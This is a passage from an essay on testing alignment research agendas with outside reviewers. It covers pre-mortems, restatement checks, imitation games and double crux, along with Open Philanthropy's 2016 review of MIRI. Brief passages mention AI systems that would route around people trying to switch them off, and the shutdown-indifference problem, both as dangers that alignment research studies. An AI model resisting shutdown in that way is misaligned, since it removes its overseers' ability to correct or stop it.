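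People can satisfy such a rule by writing "our concept was wrong", which is as uninformative as "bad luck", so the leader should ask for the story behind it. One such story might be that in the spring of 2028 the team altered what it took to be the goal record in a new model, and the agent's plans changed for coding tasks but not for anything else. Writing a story this specific also gives the team an experiment to run now.

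In a second round, the leader can rule out the usual excuses by announcing that the agenda contributed nothing even though very capable AI arrived later than expected, money was plentiful, and developers gave the team every model it asked for. Any cause the team writes then has to be about the problem, the research or the people doing it.

Outsiders can also list possible causes of failure before they see the team's list. They have less reason to protect the central concept, and the team most needs to look at the causes that only outsiders name. Outsiders know less about the work, so some of their causes will be generic or mistaken. An hour of listing causes also can't replace a red team's detailed critique. None of the experiments above tested these remedies.

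A team may be less candid if it expects a funder to read the list. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who write about using pre-mortems for government strategy, warn that leaks could undermine support for a plan and that participants can use the exercise to water the plan down. They point out that a plan with very little risk may have little or no upside. For these reasons they have run pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An alignment team can't keep the whole exercise private and unwritten, because somebody has to check the early signs and outsiders need to see the causes. But it can write its first list in private and then show outsiders the sorted version without saying who suggested what.

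### Ambitious agendas that have not paid off

One way to judge the exercise is to ask what it would have caught in the past. Published retrospectives on alignment agendas are rare, and the most relevant one covers the strategy of a whole community. The second part of *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of blog posts from April of that year, gives five reasons for the author's growing pessimism since 2024:

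- AI companies' voluntary safety commitments seem unlikely to hold.
- AI has progressed quickly, which leaves less time for plans that needed more.
- The AI safety community has concentrated its talent in one company, Anthropic.
- The current US administration opposes much of what the community wanted.
- Ambitious technical research has largely not paid off.

A pre-mortem in early 2024 could have named most of these. Companies can weaken a voluntary commitment whenever it becomes burdensome, and the United States had an election coming. In one of Klein's sessions, somebody similarly blamed a project's failure partly on a government agency revising its policies. Faster progress was also an obvious possibility. A team that listed only outside causes would have been right about much of what happened, and it should keep such causes on its list. The author did not blame everything on outsiders,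 since the concentration of talent was at least partly the community's own choice.

The item about research is different because it gives a result without a cause, which is roughly how the leader of a pre-mortem would begin. The examples include ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge and on heuristic arguments (explanations of a model's behaviour that are less strict than proofs), singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how models learn), and AI scientists designed not to act as agents. Work continues on all of them, but according to *Have we already lost?* none "has really paid off in a massive way".

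The author wrote the post very quickly and had many other subjects to cover, so the missing explanation is no evidence about what went wrong. But the possible causes differ greatly. An agenda's concepts may not fit real networks, or they may fit and the mathematics may take another ten years. The research may have answered its question without producing anything a developer could use. Too few people may have worked on it. A funder considering a similar agenda would want to avoid one whose concepts don't fit, might wait for the mathematics, and could pay for more researchers if there were too few.

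In ARC's game of builder and breaker, one plausible story of failure is enough to reject a proposal. Researchers can play this game very well for years and reject every proposal, including some that would have worked on the systems developers were going to build. In a pre-mortem at the start, ARC could have written "We never found an algorithm that met our standard" as a possible cause of failure under the answer about help, with a year in which the breaker won every round as its early sign. This is an illustration, and the actual reasons may be different. Researchers playing the game test each algorithm but take the standard for granted, and a pre-mortem gives them an occasion to ask whether they chose the right one.

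## Choosing the outsiders and checking that they understood

The goal-reading team has a table of premises and a list of ways it could fail, and now needs people to show them to. Researchers who work on similar problems can follow the document in an afternoon, but they probably share its assumptions. Researchers in distant fields are less likely to share them, but may not know enough to follow the argument.

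Field's survey suggests that the people nearest to an alignment agenda already mostly agree with it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on the statement that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. For the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, the averages were 1.6 and 3.3. Only about ten safety researchers answered, most of them from one fellowship, so the exact figures are unreliable. But a team that tested its account of the problem on safety researchers like these would rarely hear an objection.

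### How closeness changes a judgement

Working in the same field doesn't necessarily make people lenient. In a grant-reviewing experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), the people who knew a topic best gave the lowest scores. The team worked with a US medical school on a real competition for research ideas about endocrine disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had published on the subject and some of whom had no connection with it, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it. The team measured how close a proposal was to an evaluator's expertise by comparing keywords describing the proposal with those on the evaluator's own publications.

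The evaluators closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower than those furthest from it did. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the difference can't be due to specialists getting worse proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's faults, and the scores showed no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests. But nobody knows which proposals were best, so the specialists may have been too harsh.

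The most novel fifth of proposals also scored clearly lower, although among the least novel ones a little more novelty helped. A proposal counted as novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may simply have been worse. Close and distant evaluators marked them down by about the same amount.

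For an alignment team, this suggests that approval from someone in a distant field is weaker evidence than approval from someone in a neighbouring one, because the distant reader may have missed the faults. It also suggests that people in more distant fields won't be more receptive to a team's unusual concepts. The comparison is loose, since even the most distant evaluator was a medical researcher, much closer to endocrine disease than most philosophers are to neural networks. The evaluators also couldn't question the people who wrote the proposals, and nobody checked what the evaluators had understood, so some of the low scores for novel ideas may have come from misreadings.

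One outsider is too few. After Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for differences in proposal quality and evaluator generosity, individual scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The average of five such scores would typically be off by about 0.8 points, nearly as large as the whole effect of closeness.

### What different outsiders can judge

The table compares four kinds of outsider. Generalist forecasters are people with a good record of predicting events in many subjects. The hours are rough estimates for a capable person who starts from a two- or three-page document, and they include a conversation with its authors.

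| Outsider | Can judge | Often cannot judge | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Whether experiments support a premise, and whether a concept could describe something in a real network | Whether an abstract concept is coherent | 5 to 10 hours, mostly on the case for the problem |
| Mathematician | Whether a proof is correct and what it assumes | Whether real systems satisfy the assumptions | 10 to 40 hours, mostly on definitions |
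| Philosopher | Whether a word keeps the same meaning throughout, and whether the conclusion follows | Whether an experiment was any good | 15 to 30 hours, mostly on how models work |
| Generalist forecaster | Whether the probabilities are consistent, and how often similar projects succeed | Any technical premise, without an expert's help | 10 to 20 hours, mostly on the history of similar research |

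Most forecasters and some philosophers are not informed outsiders for a whole technical agenda, but they can judge the parts that don't require technical skill. The second premise of goal reading, that an agent keeps an internal record of what its plan is for and acts on it, needs two kinds of reader. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether an experiment altered the supposed record and changed the agent's plans. A philosopher can ask whether everything that passes this test counts as a goal, since altering an agent's record of the weather might also change its plans. A mathematician would have little to do here but would be essential for agent foundations.

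But at least one person has to read the whole document. The team's original argument had no premise about whether overseers could use the readings, and if each outsider had checked only one premise, they could all have approved that draft.

Few people have the right skills, no stake in the agenda and twenty free hours, as Open Philanthropy found when it looked for reviewers of MIRI's work. A team that can't find such people should say which of its premises no independent reviewer has examined.

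### AI researchers as readers

Machine-learning researchers are the natural choice for most agendas, but they may know little of the vocabulary. In Field's survey, 33 percent of the experts had either never heard of the alignment problem or only heard of it. The figure was 77 percent for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. But it was also 43 percent for empirical risk minimisation, the standard machine-learning idea of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data. AI researchers specialise, so a document that relies on technical terms from their own field will also be unclear to some of them.

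The respondents rated their own familiarity, so the ratings may be too high. Field published the survey in early 2025, and more researchers may know the terms now. A team can check whether its outsiders do by asking them to define the terms.

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns asked roughly 28 researchers, drawn at random from those with papers at three major machine-learning conferences in 2021, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety, which took about three and a half hours in total. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each item and how informative it was. Their overall favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and a talk by Joseph Carlsmith came last.

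Carlsmith's talk was based on the same work on power-seeking AI that breaks the argument into numbered premises, which makes the argument unusually easy to examine. Evidently, readers may not like an argument even when they can examine it, and they may like one without examining it. One reader suggested in a comment on the study that Steinhardt's posts may have done well because they made few controversial claims and barely mentioned alignment.

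The study was a small pilot. Everyone got the items in the same order and knew who had written them, and the ratings for how much people liked the top two (5.7 and 5.4 out of 7) were too close to rank them. It was also run when far fewer people had used a capable language model. The recurring complaints are probably still useful. Participants disliked philosophical approaches and speculation, and wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. An outsider who calls goal reading "too speculative" has not yet given a reasoned rejection. The team should ask which premise they find speculative, and what evidence for it they would expect to exist by now.

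### Restating the answer

The simplest way to check understanding is to have the outsider explain the answer back. After reading the document and questioning the authors, the outsider writes a page in their own words, avoiding the team's special terms. The authors accept or correct each sentence, and the outsider revises the page.

In November 2021, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, emailed a draft summary of a debate to its two participants to check. They were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) includes the corrections.

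Shah had called one line of reasoning Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky objected that he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised other things for someone else. Shah then asked whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view a great deal, or almost not at all because he had several others. In the published summary (Shah, 2022), the phrase became "His argument in this dialogue". Every team should answer Shah's question, since an outsider can otherwise spend hours refuting an argument that the team would happily give up.

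Another correction was harder to make. Shah had written that catastrophe was likely "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" that an AI's plans aim at. Yudkowsky replied that this was "not my ontology", and that Shah should say only that catastrophe was likely by default. Shah asked whether he should also change an earlier sentence, which said that training does not constrain those goals, and noted that the argument seemed to need something like it. Authors who reject a concept in one sentence have to check every other sentence that uses it.

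Authors also need to distinguish disagreeing with an idea from correcting a summary of it. In his draft, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky considered one of Ngo's proposals plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal was "just not plausible". He was criticising the idea, but Ngo had to ask whether he meant the idea or Shah's summary of it. Shah had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called the proposal one of the more plausible miracles that could happen. People can quote an author's words without understanding them, which is another reason to ask for a restatement in different words.

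An outsider with a good memory and a talent for paraphrase may be able to write an acceptable page without understanding the answer, so the outsider should also apply it to a new case. Yudkowsky tells a story about the physicist Richard Feynman sitting in on a class that was discussing "essential objects". Feynman asked whether a brick was one, and everyone in the room turned out to have a different idea of what that would mean.

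For goal reading, the new case might be an agent that a user has told to book the cheapest flight and that is about to choose one with a twenty-hour stopover. The outsider is asked what a goal reading would show. Someone who has only memorised the document will say it would reveal a misaligned goal, but someone who has understood the fourth premise will say it might show "book the cheapest flight", which is what the user asked for, so the overseer would approve.

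An outsider passes this check if the authors accept every sentence of the restatement and the outsider's answer to the new case agrees with one the authors wrote down beforehand.

### Passing for an insider

Authors who judge restatements of their own work can be too generous to someone who flatters them or too strict with a critic. Other people can judge the restatements instead, without knowing who wrote them.

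The economist Bryan Caplan proposed one such method, the ideological Turing test, in a blog post for Econlib (2011). Someone passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Paul Krugman had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think but that conservatives couldn't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested testing this by joining five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

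Caplan also thought that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still disagree, and more likely to be correct if almost everyone who can explain it ends up agreeing. He called this criterion imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views. Alignment agendas are often idiosyncratic, and the people who take the trouble to learn one may already have found it attractive.

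The law professor Ilya Somin tried to argue as a liberal would, and described the reactions in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011). More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But they knew beforehand that he was a libertarian, so they were looking for mistakes.

To use the method on goal reading, the team could have four of its members and one outsider answer the same questions in writing, such as "Why would an overseer need this?" An editor would make the answers similar in length and style. Ten people who know the agenda well would then each guess which set came from the outsider. If they guessed independently and at random, about two would be right, and there would be only a 3 percent chance that five or more would be. The outsider passes if the judges do no better than chance. A small team may not have ten such judges, and with fewer, luck affects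 the result more.

The sociologist Harry Collins has tried something similar with questions about physics. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment, but he could talk with them about their work. He calls this ability interactional expertise and tests it with an "imitation game". He told Scientific American in *Scientists Know Better Than You--Even When They're Wrong* that the original version involved colour-blind people, who have spent their lives hearing others talk about colour.

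In a trial that he reported in 2006, Collins, who is not a physicist, answered seven technical questions written by a gravitational-wave physicist. Another physicist in the field answered the same questions. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) and a news report from the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), both give these verdicts.

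Collins repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions and more people. This time the judges marked each answer from 1 to 4, so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Average total from gravitational-wave physicists | Average total from social scientists unfamiliar with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
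| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

When gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, they clearly separated their own group and Collins from everyone else, but social scientists unfamiliar with the field could not. Of two physicists from other specialities, one gave the gravitational-wave physicists much higher marks than everybody else, including Collins, and the other's marks were close to random. The judge of an imitation game therefore has to know the field, and a funder without that knowledge can't tell from an outsider's fluent answers whether the outsider has understood.

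The astronomers' low marks are a reason for caution about choosing outsiders from neighbouring fields. The best of them had heard talks by gravitational-wave researchers and read papers in the field while serving on peer-review and policy committees. Most outsiders will be less prepared, though following a three-page argument takes less detailed knowledge than answering the astronomers' questions did.

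Even Collins's knowledge went out of date. When asked about the benefits of building a detector underground, he was sure that he was right and the physicists were wrong. After many enquiries, he found that his explanation had been correct ten years earlier and that he had missed a change in the field. If an outsider who knows an agenda well objects to something its authors no longer believe, the objection has to be set aside, however good it is.

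An outsider passes an imitation game if expert judges can't pick them out, or if their marks are close to the insiders' own. This is far too much to ask of someone with ten hours to spare. It would suit a grant-maker's specialist who follows an agenda for years, but someone who has learned enough to pass may no longer be much of an outsider. During the years when he learned the most, Collins spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, and he writes that he came to like both them and their project.

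### Looking for a crux

An outsider who understands an answer and disagrees with it should be able to say what would change their mind. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, developed a method called double crux for two people who disagree. A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Each person lists the claims that their own conclusion depends on, and they compare lists until they find a crux that they share and disagree about. Then they look for evidence about that claim instead of arguing about the original one.

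CFAR's own essay compares its instructions to a folk recipe. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in the organisation's handbook, lists the method's status as "Preliminary/tentative". The reason to use it is that it seems sensible, not that anyone has shown it works better than an ordinary careful conversation.

The team's table of premises makes a double crux easier to find. Suppose an outsider agrees with all of the team's probabilities except the one for the second premise, about goal records, which the outsider puts at 0.2 and the team at 0.7. Multiplying the probabilities gives the outsider less than 0.05, compared with the team's 0.16. If both sides think the agenda deserves funding only above 0.10, this premise is a double crux, because either side would change its conclusion if it adopted the other's figure.

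Some disagreements have no single crux. Another outsider might give 0.3 to both the second premise and the fifth, that the approach will work on more capable agents. The team gave the fifth 0.6. This outsider's product is about 0.03. Accepting the team's figure for the second premise alone would raise it to 0.08, and accepting it for the fifth alone would raise it to 0.07. Neither reaches 0.10, so the outsider would have to change their mind about both premises. A pair looking for a single crux could argue for a long time about either premise, even though settling it would not be enough.

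The search can also reveal a misunderstanding that the restatement missed. Suppose the outsider's crux is whether language models are conscious. Nothing in the table depends on that, so the team has to work out whether the outsider has read "goal" as meaning a conscious desire or has found a premise that the team didn't know it was using.

The outsider passes this check when both sides can write down the crux in the same words, the authors agree that their case depends on it, and each side says what evidence would change its mind. Shah came close to this in the opinion he drafted to go with his summary. He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether a narrow AI system could do alignment research better than people, because he thought much of the disagreement depended on it. Shah expected the simple rules of thumb in today's systems to become gradually less shallow, and thought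 Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

### The 2021 debates

Even these checks may leave people arguing about who has understood whom. From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky held long written debates with several other researchers, mainly Ngo and Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC. MIRI published the logs. Ngo and Christiano already worked on alignment, so they were much better prepared than an informed outsider would be.

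The conditions were good too. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked in a written chat moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI, and Ngo and Soares kept running summaries for others to comment on. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to prevent every other AI from destroying the world would have to search possible plans and select the highest-scoring ones. He called this consequentialism, and thought it very dangerous by default. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and steers around mirrors to hit a distant target. People who try to switch the AI off are another obstacle, like the fog, and the plan must somehow correct for every obstacle except them.

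Ngo doubted that this concept was much use for predicting what real systems would do, and asked for impressive predictions that it had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought the request was confused. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but nobody expects a discovery like that from probability theory, which is a different kind of idea. He thought Ngo should have asked how we know that real systems come close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first had to ask, "Does the abstraction even make sense?" He explained that "you have the abstraction in your head, and I don't", and that predictions would help him tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor.

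Yudkowsky thought Ngo had misunderstood what kind of idea consequentialism was, while Ngo thought he had understood it well enough to suspect that it was too vague to predict anything. When they discussed whether doubts about an older idea, that AI would become powerful by improving itself, should also count against consequentialism, Ngo restated what he took to be Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky answered that the two ideas were very different in the first place. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky thought that directly explaining his model of what separates humans from chimpanzees would be the wrong move, so Ngo had no direct explanation to restate. Ngo later came to think that the obstacle was the concepts outsiders bring with them.

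Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano was about how quickly AI would change the world. Christiano expected steady growth from existing methods, and Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump after some new discovery. In a 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from the present. Christiano was comparing the two scenarios at the point when superintelligence arrives, and in his scenario AI would already have changed a great deal by then. Both statements can be true, and a restatement that said what "sooner" was relative to would have shown this quickly.

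They also disagreed about what Christiano's view implied. In November Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned to play Atari games from very little experience. Yudkowsky wrote that this result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. Whether it did depends on whether Yudkowsky had the view right, which is easier to settle if the person who holds it has signed a list of predictions beforehand. Christiano had tried something like this in September, when he, Cotra and Yudkowsky were discussing AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction of how the quality of chess programs had changed over time and whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump, both of which anyone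 could look up.

Ngo's doubt about consequentialism exposes a problem with the three results defined at the start. An outsider who can't restate the answer counts as not having understood it, even if their objection is that the answer is too vague for anyone to restate. Authors could dismiss every such critic by refusing to accept any restatement. A team can check whether the answer is too vague by separately asking several of its own members whether the concept applies to each of the same ten cases. For goal reading, the cases might include a chess program, a thermostat, and an agent that always copies its user's last request. If the members give conflicting answers, the concept is vague and the outsider was right. If the members agree and the outsider still can't predict their answers, the members know something they haven't yet managed to explain.

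## A full run of the test on MIRI's agent foundations agenda, 2016 to 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI but found its research hard to judge. MIRI worked outside academia on problems that belonged to no single field, so few people clearly had the right background. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from academics and from its own technical advisers, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research was supposed to make AI safer. MIRI predicted the reviewers' conclusions before the reviews began and responded to the actual conclusions afterwards.

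### What MIRI was looking for

The review covered the core of agent foundations, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design. MIRI wanted a complete account of reasoning and decision-making, including how a system should reason about itself.

One of the main topics was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic or arithmetic already settles. For example, nobody has calculated the 10^30th decimal digit of π, so a sensible probability that it is a 5 is one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because the digit follows from the definition of π, and the theory requires anyone who is certain of some facts to be certain of everything that follows from them. The probability has to be 0 or 1, even for someone with no way of finding out which.

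Real reasoners are in this position all the time, because they can't work out every consequence of what they know. A programmer can have a program's full code and still not know whether it will ever crash. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, expected any artificial general intelligence to face the same problem. He thought that people couldn't align such a system unless its abstract reasoning was reliable, and he doubted that they could make it reliable without a theory of good reasoning under these limits.

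Soares also described the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. Let f be a function that takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the world will be if the AI takes it. The AI needs an action that makes f large, but it can never compute f exactly, so it has to estimate. Researchers didn't know how to do this properly even in principle, which worried him. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7", and Soares wasn't proposing to build AI out of it.

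### The design of the review

Open Philanthropy asked for results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It preferred work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. This also avoided older papers that Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write. MIRI sent five results:

- *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them. If two claims are known to be incompatible, for example, their probabilities add up to at most 1.
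- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gives a way to learn from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should think a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3.
- *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy about approximating answers that are too expensive to compute.
- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* is about a computer program that checks mathematical proofs.
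- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, was a more general method that grew out of attempts to combine the first two.

An AI that redesigns itself would have to trust the reasoning of a system at least as powerful as itself. The natural rule is "if a statement is provable, it is true", but Gödel's theorems show that a system can't have this rule about itself in full generality. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented a version of the rule in a proof checker called HOL4. They did so by assuming that there is a large cardinal, an infinity so large that standard set theory can't prove it exists. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they built on work by Kumar and others, who had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for HOL to prove something.

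The eight external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy wanted them to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. It left its technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, to judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much it would help with the risk from AI to have more results like these. (Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.)

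Two advisers read each of the four papers. Most papers also had two external reviewers, but the theorem-proving paper had one because qualified people were hard to find. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing it presented. Finally, the advisers and the staff responsible for the grant met for a day to compare impressions.

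Dividing the questions was sensible, since a professor can tell whether a theorem is new without having a view on AI catastrophe. But as a result, the external reviewers barely tested the foundational answers, and the four advisers and Dewey had to do it instead. Both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before, so they were better prepared than most outsiders but less independent.

### The verdict and the grant

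The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the theorem-proving paper. Its external reviewer thought it technically impressive and said that relatively few computer scientists could have done it. Opinions on *Optimal Predictors* were very mixed. After discussing all the reviewed work with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

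The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought it could help but expected progress to be difficult. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgement of the agenda's potential particularly tentative and wasn't confident that it fully understood the research.

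Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. The alternative was about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Several reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when almost nobody else was, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its reviewers could be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The size of the grant is therefore a poor measure of how well the agenda did in the test.

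### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Soares how likely each paper was to get a "bad", "meh" or "good" response. The table shows Soares's forecasts for the external reviewers.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer liked the general area but not the problems MIRI had chosen; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
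| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One reviewer found problems in the proofs; the other thought the paper added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only external reviewer was impressed |

The reviewers didn't use Soares's three labels, so the comparison is rough. He was about right on the first two papers. He underestimated the theorem-proving paper, expecting most readers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel. But an event forecast at 10 percent should happen one time in ten, and this was one paper with one external reviewer.

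Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* couldn't confirm the main result, partly because the proof treated a random quantity as fixed. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

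The papers were an odd choice. Soares had given the two logical uncertainty papers low odds of a good review because neither was very interesting alone. MIRI had been surprised that the simple ways of doing the two things they described seemed incompatible. Soares considered the two papers a single result and had suggested another paper, about agents that predict one another, as the fifth. He gave that one a better than 40 percent chance of a good review, but it didn't meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria.

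Soares's forecasts about the advisers bear more directly on the foundational answers. He expected everyone except Christiano to be unsure why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. He wrote that he would be very surprised if an adviser claimed to understand exactly why MIRI thought the topic important, understood the result, and still concluded that it had no bearing on the problem.

The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* could only speculate about MIRI's reasons. The adviser's first guess was that self-modifying agents would eventually rebuild themselves to fit a theory of ideal reasoning, so it would be safer to start with agents that already fitted it. Soares found this plausible but said it wasn't one of his main concerns. He more or less agreed with some of the other guesses but didn't think they included his central reasons for caring.

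An adviser who reviewed the theorem-proving paper objected that problems with self-reference were unlikely to trouble practical AI, because a system could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use. Soares agreed with most of this and traced the disagreement to two other claims. Compared with the advisers, he thought that it would be much harder to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first. These look like the real cruxes, and no one could have settled either by checking the proofs.

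### The warning that reviewers would not be impressed

MIRI had also warned that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy reported the warning but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

If MIRI's warning was right, an unimpressed reviewer is weak evidence against its research, and a rare impressed one could be strong evidence for it (a later section works out the probabilities that determine how strong). It also counts in MIRI's favour that it gave the warning beforehand, when the warning could not yet be an excuse. But a group that had discovered nothing could have given the same warning and been just as accurate. To make the warning testable, MIRI would have had to say how much discussion was enough and what a reviewer would think afterwards.

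Dewey came closest to providing that test, and after about 100 hours he was still unconvinced. Soares had expected a gap between MIRI and most of the advisers, but the size of the gap with Dewey surprised him. One critic wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than a research group. The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable.

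Soares later blamed himself for much of the wasted time. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, which revealed that in many places he had come away with a very different idea from the one Soares thought he had explained. Soares concluded that he should have asked Dewey much earlier to explain the ideas back to him.

Dewey and Soares had also spent a long time on the wrong question. Dewey kept asking which specific failure would occur if an AI's programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, and he said clearly only later that MIRI mostly didn't choose problems that way. MIRI expected a better theory of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure at once, just as probability theory helps engineers with problems its inventors never considered. This is a fair objection to always asking which failure an agenda would prevent. But a researcher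 who gives this answer still has to say what designers would do with the theory, because otherwise the same answer could justify almost any basic research on reasoning.

### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky had written his main defence before the reviews. He argued that progress in AI safety at that stage mostly meant getting clearer about problems, which seldom requires difficult mathematics. His example was "utility indifference", the problem of designing an AI so that it has no reason to either prevent or cause its own shutdown. He thought someone who knows this problem is unsolved is far ahead of someone who has only joked that it might be dangerous to hold the off switch. The first proposed solution failed completely, but Yudkowsky thought it was valuable because it taught people what they had to solve.

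Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually worked to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. He expected a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years to think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Similarly, the basic idea of a causal model in Judea Pearl's work on causation is simple, though proving everything Pearl said about it is hard. Yudkowsky also said that wherever MIRI's own solutions looked difficult, its researchers were still flailing around in a subject that confused them. By this standard, the paper that most impressed its reviewer might be the least useful.

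Good and unimportant ideas can both look obvious once somebody has explained them, so a reviewer who finds a paper easy can't tell from this which kind it contains. The reviewers also had complaints that weren't about difficulty. One wanted natural examples in which the *Inductive Coherence* algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness. Another reviewer of the same paper asked why its properties were the right ones to want. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers later pointed out that such questions are about whether the theory addresses its problem, not about how clever the theorems are.

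Soares's own defence was that MIRI's researchers used mathematical judgement to choose what to work on, and he wrote that "inchoate mathematical intuitions" were very hard to pass on to someone else. The researchers noticed places where the best existing models of reasoning broke down, and chose which to follow up in the hope of finding something deeper. He also thought MIRI could do most good on questions that didn't suit the established methods of computer science, since some deep problems might be easy for anyone willing to approach them strangely. For example, MIRI had used Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a system can prove about its own proofs, to show how programs that aren't identical can cooperate without being exploited.

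Experts in many fields have intuitions that they can't fully explain, and people trust those intuitions because of the experts' record. Soares accepted this standard and hoped that outsiders would find MIRI's intuitions easier to judge as it solved its problems or failed to. Until then, his defence gave Open Philanthropy a reason to be patient, but not much reason to believe that MIRI's intuitions were better than those of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

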